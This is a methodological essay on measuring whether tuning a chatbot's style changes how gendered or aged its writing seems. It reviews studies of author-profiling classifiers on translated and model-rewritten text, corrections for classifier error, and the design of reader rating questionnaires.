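Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, applied a gender classifier to the writing of six models. They collected open-ended questions from 175 Reddit communities, along with human comments of 100 to 300 words. They then told each model to behave like several social media users and write a set of varied comments on the same posts. The classifier, built on a compact relative of BERT, scored every comment from 0 to 1 for how likely a woman was to have written it. These are the results with the models' temperature at zero:

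| Writer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Comments above 0.5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.535 | 0.282 | 57% | 165 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.553 | 0.242 | 62% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.580 | 0.260 | 67% | 125 |
| Reddit users | 0.591 | 0.300 | 66% | 156 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.600 | 0.264 | 70% | 138 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.602 | 0.256 | 70% | 127 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.639 | 0.251 | 74% | 76 |

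Three models scored below the human mean and three above it, all by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so the models did not lean consistently towards either gender. Raising the temperature to 0.7 changed no model's mean by more than 0.013. Every model's scores varied less than people's, with compression ratios from 1.1 for Claude to 1.5 for Llama.

The similar means are weaker evidence than they seem because the models answered the same posts as the people, so a classifier that responded mostly to subject matter would give both about the same average. The lower spread is stronger evidence, but it comes from comparing thousands of people with single models that each had to invent several commenters at once. Mixtral's comments were also half as long as people's, which alone can narrow the spread of scores. The study compared models with people, not a model before and after tuning,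 so it doesn't show what tuning for directness would do.

The classifier is the biggest problem. Reddit users are anonymous, so nobody knows how many of the human comments came from women or how often the classifier was right. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich tried several classifiers and kept the one whose results looked most reasonable. To check it, they listed the forums with the highest and lowest scores. Human comments scored as most feminine in forums about baby names, toddlers, new motherhood, parenting and anime, and least feminine in forums about politics, soccer, stocks and movies. They concluded that the scores were reliable enough, but a classifier that ignored style and sorted comments by subject could pass the same check.

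A gendered word in a title may distort a comment's score. One human comment praised the hilarity and sincerity of an anime series called *100 Girlfriends*, and the classifier gave it 0.999, near certainty that a woman wrote it. The comment's enthusiasm may have raised the score, but its most obviously gendered word is "Girlfriends". Two models' replies to the same post scored 0.550 and 0.673, so the title can't be the whole explanation. At the other extreme, a human comment about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek scored 0.001, and so did Mixtral's.

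The paper describes the training data for its gender and personality classifiers only as Reddit discussions. It gives no accuracy figure for the gender classifier and doesn't explain where the gender labels came from. If they came from the forums people posted in, for example, a classifier could do well by learning topics alone. Scores from such a poorly documented classifier are fine for exploration, but a developer should test it on texts by authors whose gender is known before basing an audit on it.

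### Keeping the subject out of the score

*Topic leakage* occurs when subject matter affects a score meant to measure style. It affects human ratings too. One participant in the study by Fadaei and colleagues chatted with a model told to be "very feminine", but its familiarity with mixed martial arts reminded the participant of "my husband or brother", and the participant rated it slightly masculine.

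Giving the baseline and tuned models the same prompts removes much of the effect of topic on the classifier's scores, because both versions of an answer are about the same thing. Tuning can still change what an answer mentions. For example, a shorter answer about planning a birthday dinner might leave out an aside about the children, and the resulting change in score would look like an effect of style.

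When the topic strongly suggests one group, a real change can also barely move the probability. Suppose tuning lowers the log-odds of "woman" by 1. An answer that started at a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, but one that started at 0.999 falls only to 0.997. Averaging the shift in log-odds avoids this, though a few extreme scores can then dominate the average.

The best time to deal with topics is during training. If the classifier learns from posts about food, travel and football, the developer can test it on posts about gardening and money. The new topics have to differ in content as well as in name. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that topics with different labels can overlap, as when the training data include restaurants and the test data include cooking. A classifier can then pass the test using vocabulary it learned in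 training. Grouping similar topics and holding out whole groups for testing gives a more reliable result.

Another check is to measure how much the subject reveals without the style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) did this for a related task, in which Claude Opus 5.5 named likely authors for 34 research papers. It named at least one correct author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. In an audit, the developer could train one classifier on the prompts or a few keywords and another on the full human answers. If the first predicts gender almost as well as the second, the second has learned little about style.

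Developers can also make topics harder for the model to learn. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) hides random content words during training so that the model relies more on function words such as "the" and "of". It leaves some content words visible because a writer's choice among them can be part of the style. A developer auditing hedging should make sure the masking leaves the hedges visible.

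### Classifiers on unfamiliar ground

Even without topic leakage, a classifier may fail on a new kind of text. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, tested this with English social media conversations from a 2013 contest and blogs from 2004. In both sets the authors had reported their own gender and age. Chen and colleagues joined each author's posts into one text, then trained seven kinds of classifier on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression and of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT:

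| Prediction and test data | Logistic regression, same source | Logistic regression, other source | RoBERTa, same source | RoBERTa, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, conversations | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gender, blogs | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Age, conversations | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Age, blogs | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

After training on conversations, RoBERTa predicted gender on blogs noticeably better than guessing, which would be right half the time, so some signs of gender carried over. Age prediction became much less accurate, even though the three age groups were several years apart, which should have made the task easier. The paper gives two different sets of figures for always guessing the most common age group, ranging from 0.33 to 0.42, so it's unclear whether these age classifiers beat guessing.

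The failures arose partly because the features linked to gender differ between datasets. Chen and colleagues measured 46 features of style and sentiment in the two English datasets and found that many were linked to gender in only one of them. Auxiliary verbs and named entities were the only grammatical features linked to gender in both. Women used more adjectives in the English conversations, but men used more in a Spanish dataset from the same contest. Subject matter also caused errors. RoBERTa tended to classify men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture as women, and women who wrote about games as men.

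A 2018 contest had found similar problems when it tested gender prediction on five kinds of Italian text. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019) reports that accuracies ranged from 51% on YouTube text to 64% on children's writing, which is surprisingly low given that Italian often marks the speaker's gender grammatically. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) found that ready-made tools also did poorly. They were right about 53% of the time on Reddit comments and 47.5% on Tumblr posts, though the test included non-binary writers, whom the tools were poorly equipped to identify.

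Today a developer might ask a large language model who wrote a text instead of training a classifier, but newer tests suggest that this has not solved the problem. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer seven characteristics of users from 7,481 real conversations in PRISM. Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of the seven, gender (an F1 score of 58.6 against 49.8) and proficiency in English. On education it scored 33.0 against 59.7. Always guessing the largest group is hard to beat when that group is large, and Kimi beat random guessing on everything except education. But it named common groups, such as men and people aged 18 to 34, too often.

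Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's high error rates on smaller groups. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of post authors with 79% accuracy. Always answering "White" would have done as well, because 79% of the panel was White. Claude identified 96% of the White authors but did little better than chance on everyone else. An audit should therefore report error rates for each group separately.

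Hedging can mislead language models about age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and tentative, ending "I am unsure if I am happy". Claude Fable 5 attributed it to an adult in 8% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50% and DeepSeek V4 in 90%. When the models estimated his age without a list of options, the best came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, in only a third of trials.

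Lee chose these texts because they contradict the stereotype, and there are only three, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary writing. But they show how an audit could go wrong. If a judge treats hedges as a sign of maturity, it will rate a text as younger when the hedges are removed, whether or not older people actually hedge more. The size of that effect could also vary greatly between judges.

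A developer might therefore train the classifier on the available text most like the text it will score. For an assistant's advice, the closest match is people's answers on advice forums, and for a rewritten cover letter, it is other cover letters. In PASTEL, different people caption the same pictures. This controls the subject well, but captions are very different from both advice and cover letters, so a developer might keep PASTEL for a second classifier.

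### Calibration, rewrites and second opinions

Once the classifier is trained, its probabilities need checking, because classifiers are often too confident. The developer sorts held-out human texts by score and compares each band with the real share of women. If women wrote only 71% of the texts that scored about 0.9, the scores need to be less extreme. A common repair fits two numbers, a and b, to the held-out texts:

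corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.4, calibration changes a score of 0.9 to 0.71 and a score of 0.999 to 0.94. It also changes the size of a shift. If the average answer's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the raw drop is 40 points, but the calibrated drop is 21. The held-out texts should be about as long as the answers the classifier will score, because length strongly affects scores.

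A language model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. In Lee's test, confidence rose slightly with accuracy for Claude Fable 5, was unrelated to accuracy for two models, and was higher on wrong answers for the other three.

Next, the developer should test the classifier on human texts that a model has rewritten, as *Secret Keepers* (2024) and Sourati and colleagues did. These texts have known authors and a machine's style, so they are the closest available stand-in for a chatbot's own writing. If the classifier labels nearly every rewrite "man" regardless of who wrote the original, a masculine score for the chatbot's answers may only mean that the answers sound machine-written.

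Using several classifiers that differ in type and training data also helps, because three trained on the same blogs would share the blogs' peculiarities, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. The developer should choose the classifiers before seeing any results and publish the shift measured with each, because picking the one whose results look most sensible favours what the developer already believed.

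One of the classifiers should be a logistic regression. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it was at most 9 points less accurate than RoBERTa on text from the same source as its training data, and the developer can use its weights to divide the shift in log-odds among individual words. If hedges account for 0.3 of a 0.4 fall in log-odds, the developer should report that 0.3 on the separate line for the tuned feature.

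### Correcting for misclassification

Developers often summarize the scores as the share of answers that the classifier labels as a woman's writing. Classification errors bias this share, but a standard correction can remove the bias if the error rates are known. The correction requires a true label for each text. That label can be perceived identity, meaning whether a panel of readers would attribute the text to a woman. It can't be the author's gender, because a chatbot's answer has no author and a rewritten letter has the same author as before.

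Let p be the share that readers would attribute to a woman and q the share that the classifier does. Sensitivity, Se, is the proportion of the woman-sounding answers that the classifier labels correctly, and specificity, Sp, is the same for the other answers. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, q mixes correct labels with false alarms:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

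Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose both rates are 0.65, which is within the range of RoBERTa's accuracy for gender on unfamiliar text. The classifier labels 50% of the answers as a woman's before tuning and 44% after. The corrected shares are (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ 0.30 = 50% and (0.44 − 0.35) ÷ 0.30 = 30%. A 6-point fall in the share the classifier labels as a woman's therefore implies a 20-point fall in the share that sound like a woman's to readers.

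With these error rates, q must be between 35%, if no answers sound like a woman's, and 65%, if all of them do. A value outside this range suggests that the error rates are wrong for that text. For example, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich used a classifier that labelled 65.6% of the human comments as women's. With rates of 0.65, the corrected share would be 102%, which is impossible.

The correction also magnifies random error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and give the variance of the corrected share as approximately

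[q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that the classifier scored. Readers also judged a smaller sample to establish the error rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers in it that did and did not sound like a woman's writing. With 1,000 scored answers and 100 of each kind in the sample, the tuned model's 30% has a margin of error of 26 points either way. With 1,000 of each kind, the margin is still 13 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. Here, that would be the answers that don't sound like a woman's.

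### When tuning changes the error rates

The fall from 50% to 30% assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on both versions. Tuning can easily break this assumption. Suppose that the classifier relies heavily on hedges, while readers pay more attention to warm openings and exclamation marks. Tuning removes the hedges and leaves the rest. Readers' verdicts stay the same, but the classifier now labels fewer answers of both kinds as a woman's. It misses more of the answers that do sound like a woman's and raises fewer false alarms on the others:

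| | Baseline | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share that readers attribute to a woman | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Specificity | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Share that the classifier labels "woman" | 50% | 44% |
| Corrected with the baseline's error rates | 50% | 30% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The classifier's labels fall by the same 6 points as before, even though readers perceive no change. Only readers' judgments of the tuned answers can distinguish this case from a real fall of 20 points.

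Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. The study concerned a different task, in which a language model judged whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49.

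Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and distrusting the comparison if the two values differ. In the invented example, the value is 0.30 for both versions, so this check would not reveal a problem. Sensitivity and specificity need to be compared separately.

Using separate error rates avoids the bias but can leave hardly any precision. In the biology comparison, it gave a difference of almost zero, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. In an audit, it would start from readers' verdicts on a sample of each version's answers and use the classifier only to adjust them:

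estimate = readers' share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in all answers − classifier's share in the sample)

PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor classifier has little influence. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large.

This approach also shows how much a weak classifier helps. If half the answers sound like a woman's and both rates are 0.65, running the classifier on unlimited answers improves an estimate based on 200 reader verdicts about as much as 20 more verdicts would. If both rates are 0.9, it helps about as much as 350 more verdicts.

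## What classifiers found in translated and rewritten text

Translation provided the first large test of whether a system meant to preserve content also changes who the writer seems to be. Translation isn't supposed to alter the writer's apparent gender or age, and when researchers know who wrote the originals, they can compare a classifier's predictions for the same people before and after translation. More recent studies run this test on language models that rewrite English text, which is closer to style-tuning. Researchers did not tune a model to be more direct in any of these studies, and they asked for shorter text in only one.

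### Parliament speeches and TED talks

Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, looked for signs of gender in TED talks and in European Parliament speeches. They cut the text into blocks of about 1,000 words, each from speakers of one gender, and used 370 blocks from women and 370 from men. To keep the subject matter out, they gave the classifier only function words, such as "also" and "perhaps", and sequences of three parts of speech. The table shows its accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

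| Source and direction | Originals | Human translation | Machine translation | Gender-aware machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| Parliament, English to French | 77.3 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Parliament, English to German | 77.1 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| TED, English to French | 80.4 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 77.2 |

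Ordinary translation lowered accuracy in every case, but unevenly. Machine translation of the Parliament speeches from English into French removed 17 of the 27 points by which the classifier had beaten guessing. From French into English, it removed only 4 of 31. With 740 blocks, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance may explain some of the small gaps between human and machine translation, but not the large losses. Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that human translation hid gender more in the Parliament speeches because editors revise the proceedings heavily before publication and translators leave their own habits in the text.

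They trained a new classifier for each kind of text, so the losses don't come from applying a classifier to unfamiliar writing. This was a sensible precaution, because when they plotted English texts by their function words, originals separated from translations much more clearly than women's texts did from men's. A model's rewriting may well leave equally strong traces. They don't mention keeping the speakers in the test out of the training data, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising individual politicians.

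Translations also carried over the gender markers of the original language. The word "must" indicated a male speaker in original English but a female speaker in English translated from French, because women in the French speeches used "doit" and "doivent" ("must") more often than men did. Someone who had learned from original English how women and men write would therefore take a Frenchwoman's "must" as evidence that the speaker was a man. The words "also" and "very", which distinguished women from men in the originals, were almost useless to the classifier in the translations.

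The last column of the table covers translation systems that Rabinovich and colleagues built with separate components for women's and men's speech. They specified which component to use for each speaker. The classifier regained much of its accuracy, and translation quality hardly changed. However, the classifier may have learned to tell the components apart, since women's and men's sentences passed through different ones. In one example, a man says that a word is not "vraiment" the same as another. The human translator and the ordinary system both wrote "really", which is more common in women's English. The gender-aware system wrote "exactly", which is more typical of men. That makes the speaker's gender easier to guess, but it is no more faithful to what he said. A developer who gives a model the writer's gender and asks it to preserve their style also risks making the text more typical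 of that gender without making it more faithful to the writer.

### Reviews that sound older and more male

Rabinovich and colleagues measured how much of the gender signal disappeared, but not the direction of the errors. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) measured that direction in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*. They took about 400 Trustpilot customer reviews in each of five languages, choosing reviewers whose ages matched each country's population and nearly equal numbers of women and men. They used Google, Bing and DeepL to translate the English reviews into the other four languages and the rest into English.

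For each language, they trained a logistic regression on about 5,000 other reviews, using sequences of two to six characters. These classifiers were weak, with F1 scores for gender between 0.62 and 0.66. The table shows the share of reviews that they attributed to women. The ranges cover the three translation systems:

| Language | Original reviews | The same reviews in English | English reviews translated into this language |
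|---|---|---|---|
| German | 48% | 35–37% | 58–59% |
| French | 47% | 48–49% | 49–54% |
| Italian | 47% | 36–43% | 41–45% |
| Dutch | 49% | 44–47% | 40–43% |

The English classifier attributed 49% of the original English reviews to women, which is almost exactly right. The most striking result was for the German reviews. Women wrote half of them, but the classifier attributed barely more than a third of their English translations to women. Hovy and colleagues conclude that translation makes authors seem "older and more male".

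The evidence on age is weaker. The age classifiers scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on four age groups, and they predicted the most common group too often both before and after translation. Splitting the reviews into seven groups by decade of age suggested that the English classifier placed too many translated authors in their fifties, but it was even less accurate with seven groups than with four.

### How much of the shift comes from the classifier

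Hovy and colleagues tried to rule out biased classifiers, reasoning that a biased classifier would skew its predictions for both originals and translations, while a biased translator would skew only the translations. But the German classifier classifies the German originals and the English one classifies their translations. The argument therefore misses the possibility that each classifier could be accurate on its own country's reviews and still misclassify reviews from the other.

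Suppose that American women use three exclamation marks per review and American men two, while German women use two and German men one. The best cut-off for telling women from men is then 2.5 in the United States and 1.5 in Germany. Even if a translator preserves every exclamation mark, German women's reviews will have two in English, so the English classifier will attribute them to men. American men's reviews will have two in German, so the German classifier will attribute them to women. Predictions therefore move towards men when reviews are translated into English and towards women when they are translated into German, as they did in the real German data.

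Across the three systems, the share of reviews attributed to women fell by 12.3 percentage points when German reviews were translated into English and rose by 9.3 when English reviews were translated into German. The average of the two shifts is a fall of only 1.5 points. If differences in national style push the predictions equally far in opposite directions, they cancel out in this average, leaving the effect that translation has in both directions. The same calculation gives a rise of 2.2 points for French and falls of 7.0 for Italian and 5.5 for Dutch.

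So the most dramatic result may have little to do with translation. But the mismatch can't explain the results for Italian and Dutch, which moved towards men in both directions. Translators that default to masculine endings might explain part of the Italian shift, since a character-based classifier can distinguish "stanco" from "stanca" ("tired"), but they can't explain the Dutch one, because Dutch has no such endings. The average shift across all four languages is about 3 points towards men. Each share has a margin of error of about 5 points, so even this shift could be partly chance. It could also come from the classifiers, which weren't trained on translated text and might label its peculiarities as masculine in any language.

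The correction for classifier error described earlier also suggests that the English classifier may have made different errors on translations than on American reviews. If it is right 62% of the time for both genders, it should attribute at least 38% of any set of reviews to women, but it attributed only 35–37% of the translated German reviews to them. Sampling error could also explain a gap this small.

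The shift is still real for readers. An American who judges by American habits might mistake a German woman for a man even if the translation is flawless. The reader's expectations would then cause the mistake, and a better translator could fix it only by making her write more like an American woman.

Both studies are now dated. Rabinovich and colleagues used statistical systems that combined memorised phrases. Bianchi, Fornaciari and colleagues (2023), in *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation*, reported the same shifts, but for the same three commercial systems. No one seems to have published a repeat with current translation models. Newer work mostly tests grammar. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) found a strong male bias in ChatGPT's translations into Italian, which seemed to get worse when the prompt asked for alternatives.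 Popović and colleagues found that first-person forms in Croatian and Russian were mostly masculine. These forms do indicate the writer's gender, but through required grammatical endings rather than style.

### Members of Congress, rewritten by language models

Rewriting text within one language avoids having to compare classifiers from two countries. Sourati and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite human texts. They used twelve prompts, including "Rephrase the following text" and requests for better grammar, clarity, fluency or a more formal style. Two of the prompts are close to the tuning that developers do, one requesting "clear and straightforward language" and the other text that is "more concise while preserving meaning".

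The results for gender and age come from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, divided equally by gender, by party and among four age groups. Sourati and colleagues took each speaker's longest speeches, up to about 4,000 words in total. They trained several kinds of classifier on most of the original speeches, then tested each one on the rest, before and after rewriting. Rewriting made both traits harder to predict, lowering F1 by 0.07 for gender and 0.09 for age. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* found that rewriting research abstracts also weakens signs of the writer's native language.

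To see whether the errors favored one direction, the researchers counted how often a classifier that had labeled a speech correctly changed its label after GPT-3.5 rewrote the speech. More labels changed from female to male than from male to female (d = 0.37), and more changed from younger to older than from older to younger (d = 1.09). These effect sizes describe how consistent the imbalance was when the researchers retrained the classifiers many times, not how many speakers it affected. The shift in age may reflect greater formality, since formal writing and older authors often go together in ordinary text, as Lee points out.

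The losses are probably real but less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in gender F1 is 0.063 to 0.080, but it treats 1,372 training runs as separate observations when all of them used the same 710 people. Sourati and colleagues also kept only classifiers that had beaten guessing on the original texts. Some of these will have done so partly through luck that won't fully carry over to the rewrites, so the selection probably exaggerates the fall.

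The speeches come from Congresses between 1873 and 2017, and the first woman took her seat in 1917. Sourati and colleagues don't describe matching women and men by date, so a classifier could have learned to associate old-fashioned prose with men. A model that modernises the prose would then lower the classifier's accuracy. But modernising the prose would also make men's speeches look more like women's, the opposite of the shift they found.

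Unlike Rabinovich and colleagues, who trained new classifiers on translations, they also did not train new ones on the rewritten speeches, so their figures don't show how much information the rewriting removed. Classifiers that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, lost less accuracy than those that used word frequencies.

Sourati and colleagues also don't report the length of the rewrites. A model asked to rewrite thousands of words may return far fewer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for brevity. They did check that the rewrites kept the content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95, and four members of the team gave 20 pairs an average score of 2.97 out of 3. But the pairs they scored were Reddit stories, which are much easier to compare than long speeches.

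### Fewer hedges, and a shift that hedges can't explain

The study's supplement contains a result that bears directly on hedging. It compares how often women and men in Congress used words from standard lists, before and after rewriting. The "tentative" list includes "maybe" but also "if" and "something", so it is broader than hedges. The "social" list covers words about other people, including many pronouns. These are the averages per 100 words for GPT-3.5 with the "rephrase" prompt:

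| Word list | Women, original | Men, original | Women, rewritten | Men, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 1.30 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Social words | 8.26 | 7.51 | 6.69 | 6.14 |
| Articles ("a", "the") | 8.01 | 8.52 | 7.99 | 8.45 |

One model removed more than a third of the tentative words when given a prompt that didn't mention hedging. Every other combination of model and prompt in the comparison also reduced them, though Gemini barely did when asked to improve the grammar. The placebo rewrite described earlier therefore needs an instruction to keep every hedge.

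In these speeches, men used more tentative words than women, with a d of about 0.28. Leaper and Robnett found a difference of about the same size in conversation, but in the opposite direction. Classifiers trained on the speeches would, if anything, treat "maybe" as a slight sign of a man, so removing it should have moved their predictions towards women. The predictions moved towards men, so something else must have outweighed the loss of tentative words. This study is therefore not good evidence that cutting hedges makes writing sound masculine.

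Social words are a better candidate for explaining the shift towards men. After GPT-3.5's rephrasing, they were less frequent in women's texts than they had been in men's originals, so a classifier that had learned to link them with women would tend to label both groups as men. The gap between women and men remained, however, so a classifier trained on the rewrites could still have used it. Social words can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 hardly changed their frequency, and Sourati and colleagues say that the shift was consistent across models. Another table in the supplement, with frequencies rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also shows no drop in social words for GPT-3.5. Unless the rescaling explains the difference, one of the two tables is misleading.

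### Which cues survived

In their third study, Sourati and colleagues asked why the classifiers lost some but not all of their accuracy. They took known links between word lists and traits, confirmed them in the original texts and checked whether they were still statistically significant after rewriting. For gender, the links with social words and articles remained significant. The link with negative emotion words mostly disappeared, with d going from −0.25 to −0.09 when GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches (a negative d means men used fewer). Older members of Congress used fewer words about the future in their original speeches, but this link was no longer significant after rewriting. Their lower use of "we" was still detectable in most rewrites.

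The team concludes that rewriting weakens some cues and leaves others intact. This is plausible, but their test can't establish it, because a correlation can lose statistical significance while barely changing in size. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, went from 0.064 (p = 0.020) to 0.055 (p = 0.080), yet the paper and the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both describe it as weakened. The correlation between age and words about the future fell more, from −0.09 to −0.04, but the 95% confidence interval after rewriting (−0.11 to 0.04) includes the original value. To show that a cue weakened, the team would need to test the difference between the correlations before and after rewriting.

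### What is known about the conciseness prompt

A separate result for the conciseness prompt would be the most direct evidence available on brevity. In the paper's example, a description of someone strapped to a chair shrinks from about 40 words to 19. The shorter version omits the leather, the wood and the captive's wrists, so the rewrite removes content as well as style.

Sourati and colleagues tested classifiers on the concise rewrites, but they show the F1 scores for each prompt only as bars in a chart. They chart the direction of the errors only for the "rephrase" and grammar prompts, and say the other prompts gave similar patterns. The average over prompts is a poor substitute for the concise prompt's own score, because the loss of accuracy differed significantly between prompts, by an amount they describe as large.

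GPT-3.5's rewrites of the Congress speeches varied less in complexity than the originals, on a score that combines several measures of vocabulary with one of sentence structure. When the prompt asked for more concise text, the variance fell from 0.0197 to 0.0078, a compression ratio of 2.5. The prompt for straightforward language gave the same ratio, and plain rephrasing gave 1.8. On Facebook posts, however, the conciseness prompt left the variance almost unchanged, at 0.0092 before and 0.0094 after. Vocabulary measures also depend on length, so some of the compression in the speeches may come from the shortening itself.

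The missing numbers would not be hard to produce, since the speeches and the code are public. The useful test would be to run the same classifiers on the concise rewrites and the plain rephrasings, with the rephrasings as a control.

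## Asking readers how gendered a text sounds

Even a full set of those scores would need checking against readers' judgments, and the questionnaire's design can change the results a lot.

### Choosing the question

A questionnaire can ask readers to guess the writer's gender or to rate how feminine or masculine the writing sounds. The answers may differ, because a reader can find a letter feminine and still think a man wrote it. A guess measures perceived identity directly, so it suits a cover letter that a model has rewritten. It suits a chatbot's answer less well, because a reader who knows that no person wrote the answer has no writer whose gender to guess. A style rating works for both, but it measures perceived identity only indirectly.

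The two questions may capture much the same impression. *Perceptions of Gender and Femininity Based on Language* (Hancock, Stutts and Bass, 2014) asked 40 readers both questions about transcripts of people talking about an illness or injury. The guesses and the ratings depended on the same eight features of the language. The researchers had first replaced words that revealed the speaker's gender, such as "husband", and changed "football" to "ball". An audit needs to make similar replacements so that readers rate the style rather than the content.

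Readers can rate one text at a time on a scale, or compare the baseline and tuned answers side by side and pick the more feminine one. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used pairs to check a model judge's verdicts. Readers chose the message that sounded warmer or said that the two were the same, and their choices were coded as −1, 0 or 1 and averaged. Pairs are good at detecting small differences because each reader applies a single standard to both texts. But anyone who sees "I think it might be getting too much water" next to "It's getting too much water" can tell what the study is about, and may report the stereotype instead of an impression. Pairs also differ from ordinary use, where people see only one version. It is safer to rely mainly on scale ratings, with each reader seeing only one version of an answer, and to use pairs as a supplement.

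Another question in the same study asked which message was "more practical, more direct, or more focused on facts, achievements, or goals". Someone who picks the tuned message may have noticed only its directness, which the developer changed on purpose. Asking about each quality separately avoids this ambiguity.

Offering a neutral option can greatly change the results. In *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, Wong and Kim (2023) showed people a roughly one-minute video of someone using ChatGPT. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male. In a second study with a neutral option, 93% chose neutral, 7% chose male and nobody chose female. A forced choice can therefore make a slight lean look like a firm belief. But a neutral option can hide a slight lean, which is why Wong and Kim left the midpoint out of one of their scales. A developer can avoid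 both problems by offering a neutral option, then asking the people who chose it which gender they would pick if they had to. The share of neutral answers is also worth reporting, since tuning could make a text sound less gendered without changing the average.

The instructions should not describe feminine writing. If they describe it as warm and tentative, readers will rate hedged answers as feminine, and the ratings will reflect the instructions rather than the readers' own impressions. The instructions need only explain the scale, state that there are no right answers, and ask for a short reason with each rating. The reasons help show whether readers are responding to style or subject matter.

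### Ten ratings each for 510 texts

In *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of this kind on a larger scale. They took 510 English texts in roughly equal numbers from PASTEL and from the blogs and social media conversations that Chen, Roth and Falenska had used to test classifiers. 130 native English speakers in the United States rated up to 40 texts each. Every text received ten ratings on a scale from 1 ("very feminine") to 5 ("very masculine"), with 3 as neutral.

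In their first pilot, Chen and colleagues also asked people to guess the author's gender, but they dropped that question. Pilot raters had found the task confusing, so the final guidelines listed "key features" of each style, such as a collaborative tone or complex text, and gave examples. Raters didn't have to use the list and were encouraged to trust their intuition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have influenced some judgments. A rater might have called a text feminine only because the guidelines listed a collaborative tone as a feminine feature. The study therefore can't separate readers' own stereotypes from the ones in the guidelines.

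The wording of the question raises a similar doubt. The researchers asked how "the text" is perceived, not how the rater perceived it, hoping to draw attention to style. Some raters may have thought they were being asked what most people think, which is close to asking for the stereotype.

Agreement between raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.22 overall and 0.31 among the ratings given with the most confidence. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement, because when ten of the raters repeated the task six months later, their agreement with their own earlier ratings averaged 0.51 on a similar measure. Individual readers apparently have fairly stable views about what sounds feminine, but those views differ from person to person.

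The ratings also had little to do with the writers' gender. Based on each text's most common rating, 46% of the women's texts sounded feminine, but so did 37% of the men's. Only 28% of the men's texts sounded masculine.

To see which wording mattered, the researchers ran a regression on 114 features of the texts. Texts sounded more feminine when they had more joyful and positive words, and more masculine when their words conveyed dominance, meaning power or control. The paper's example is nutrition advice with phrases such as "It is vital to understand" and "Use these ideas", which the researchers describe as direct.

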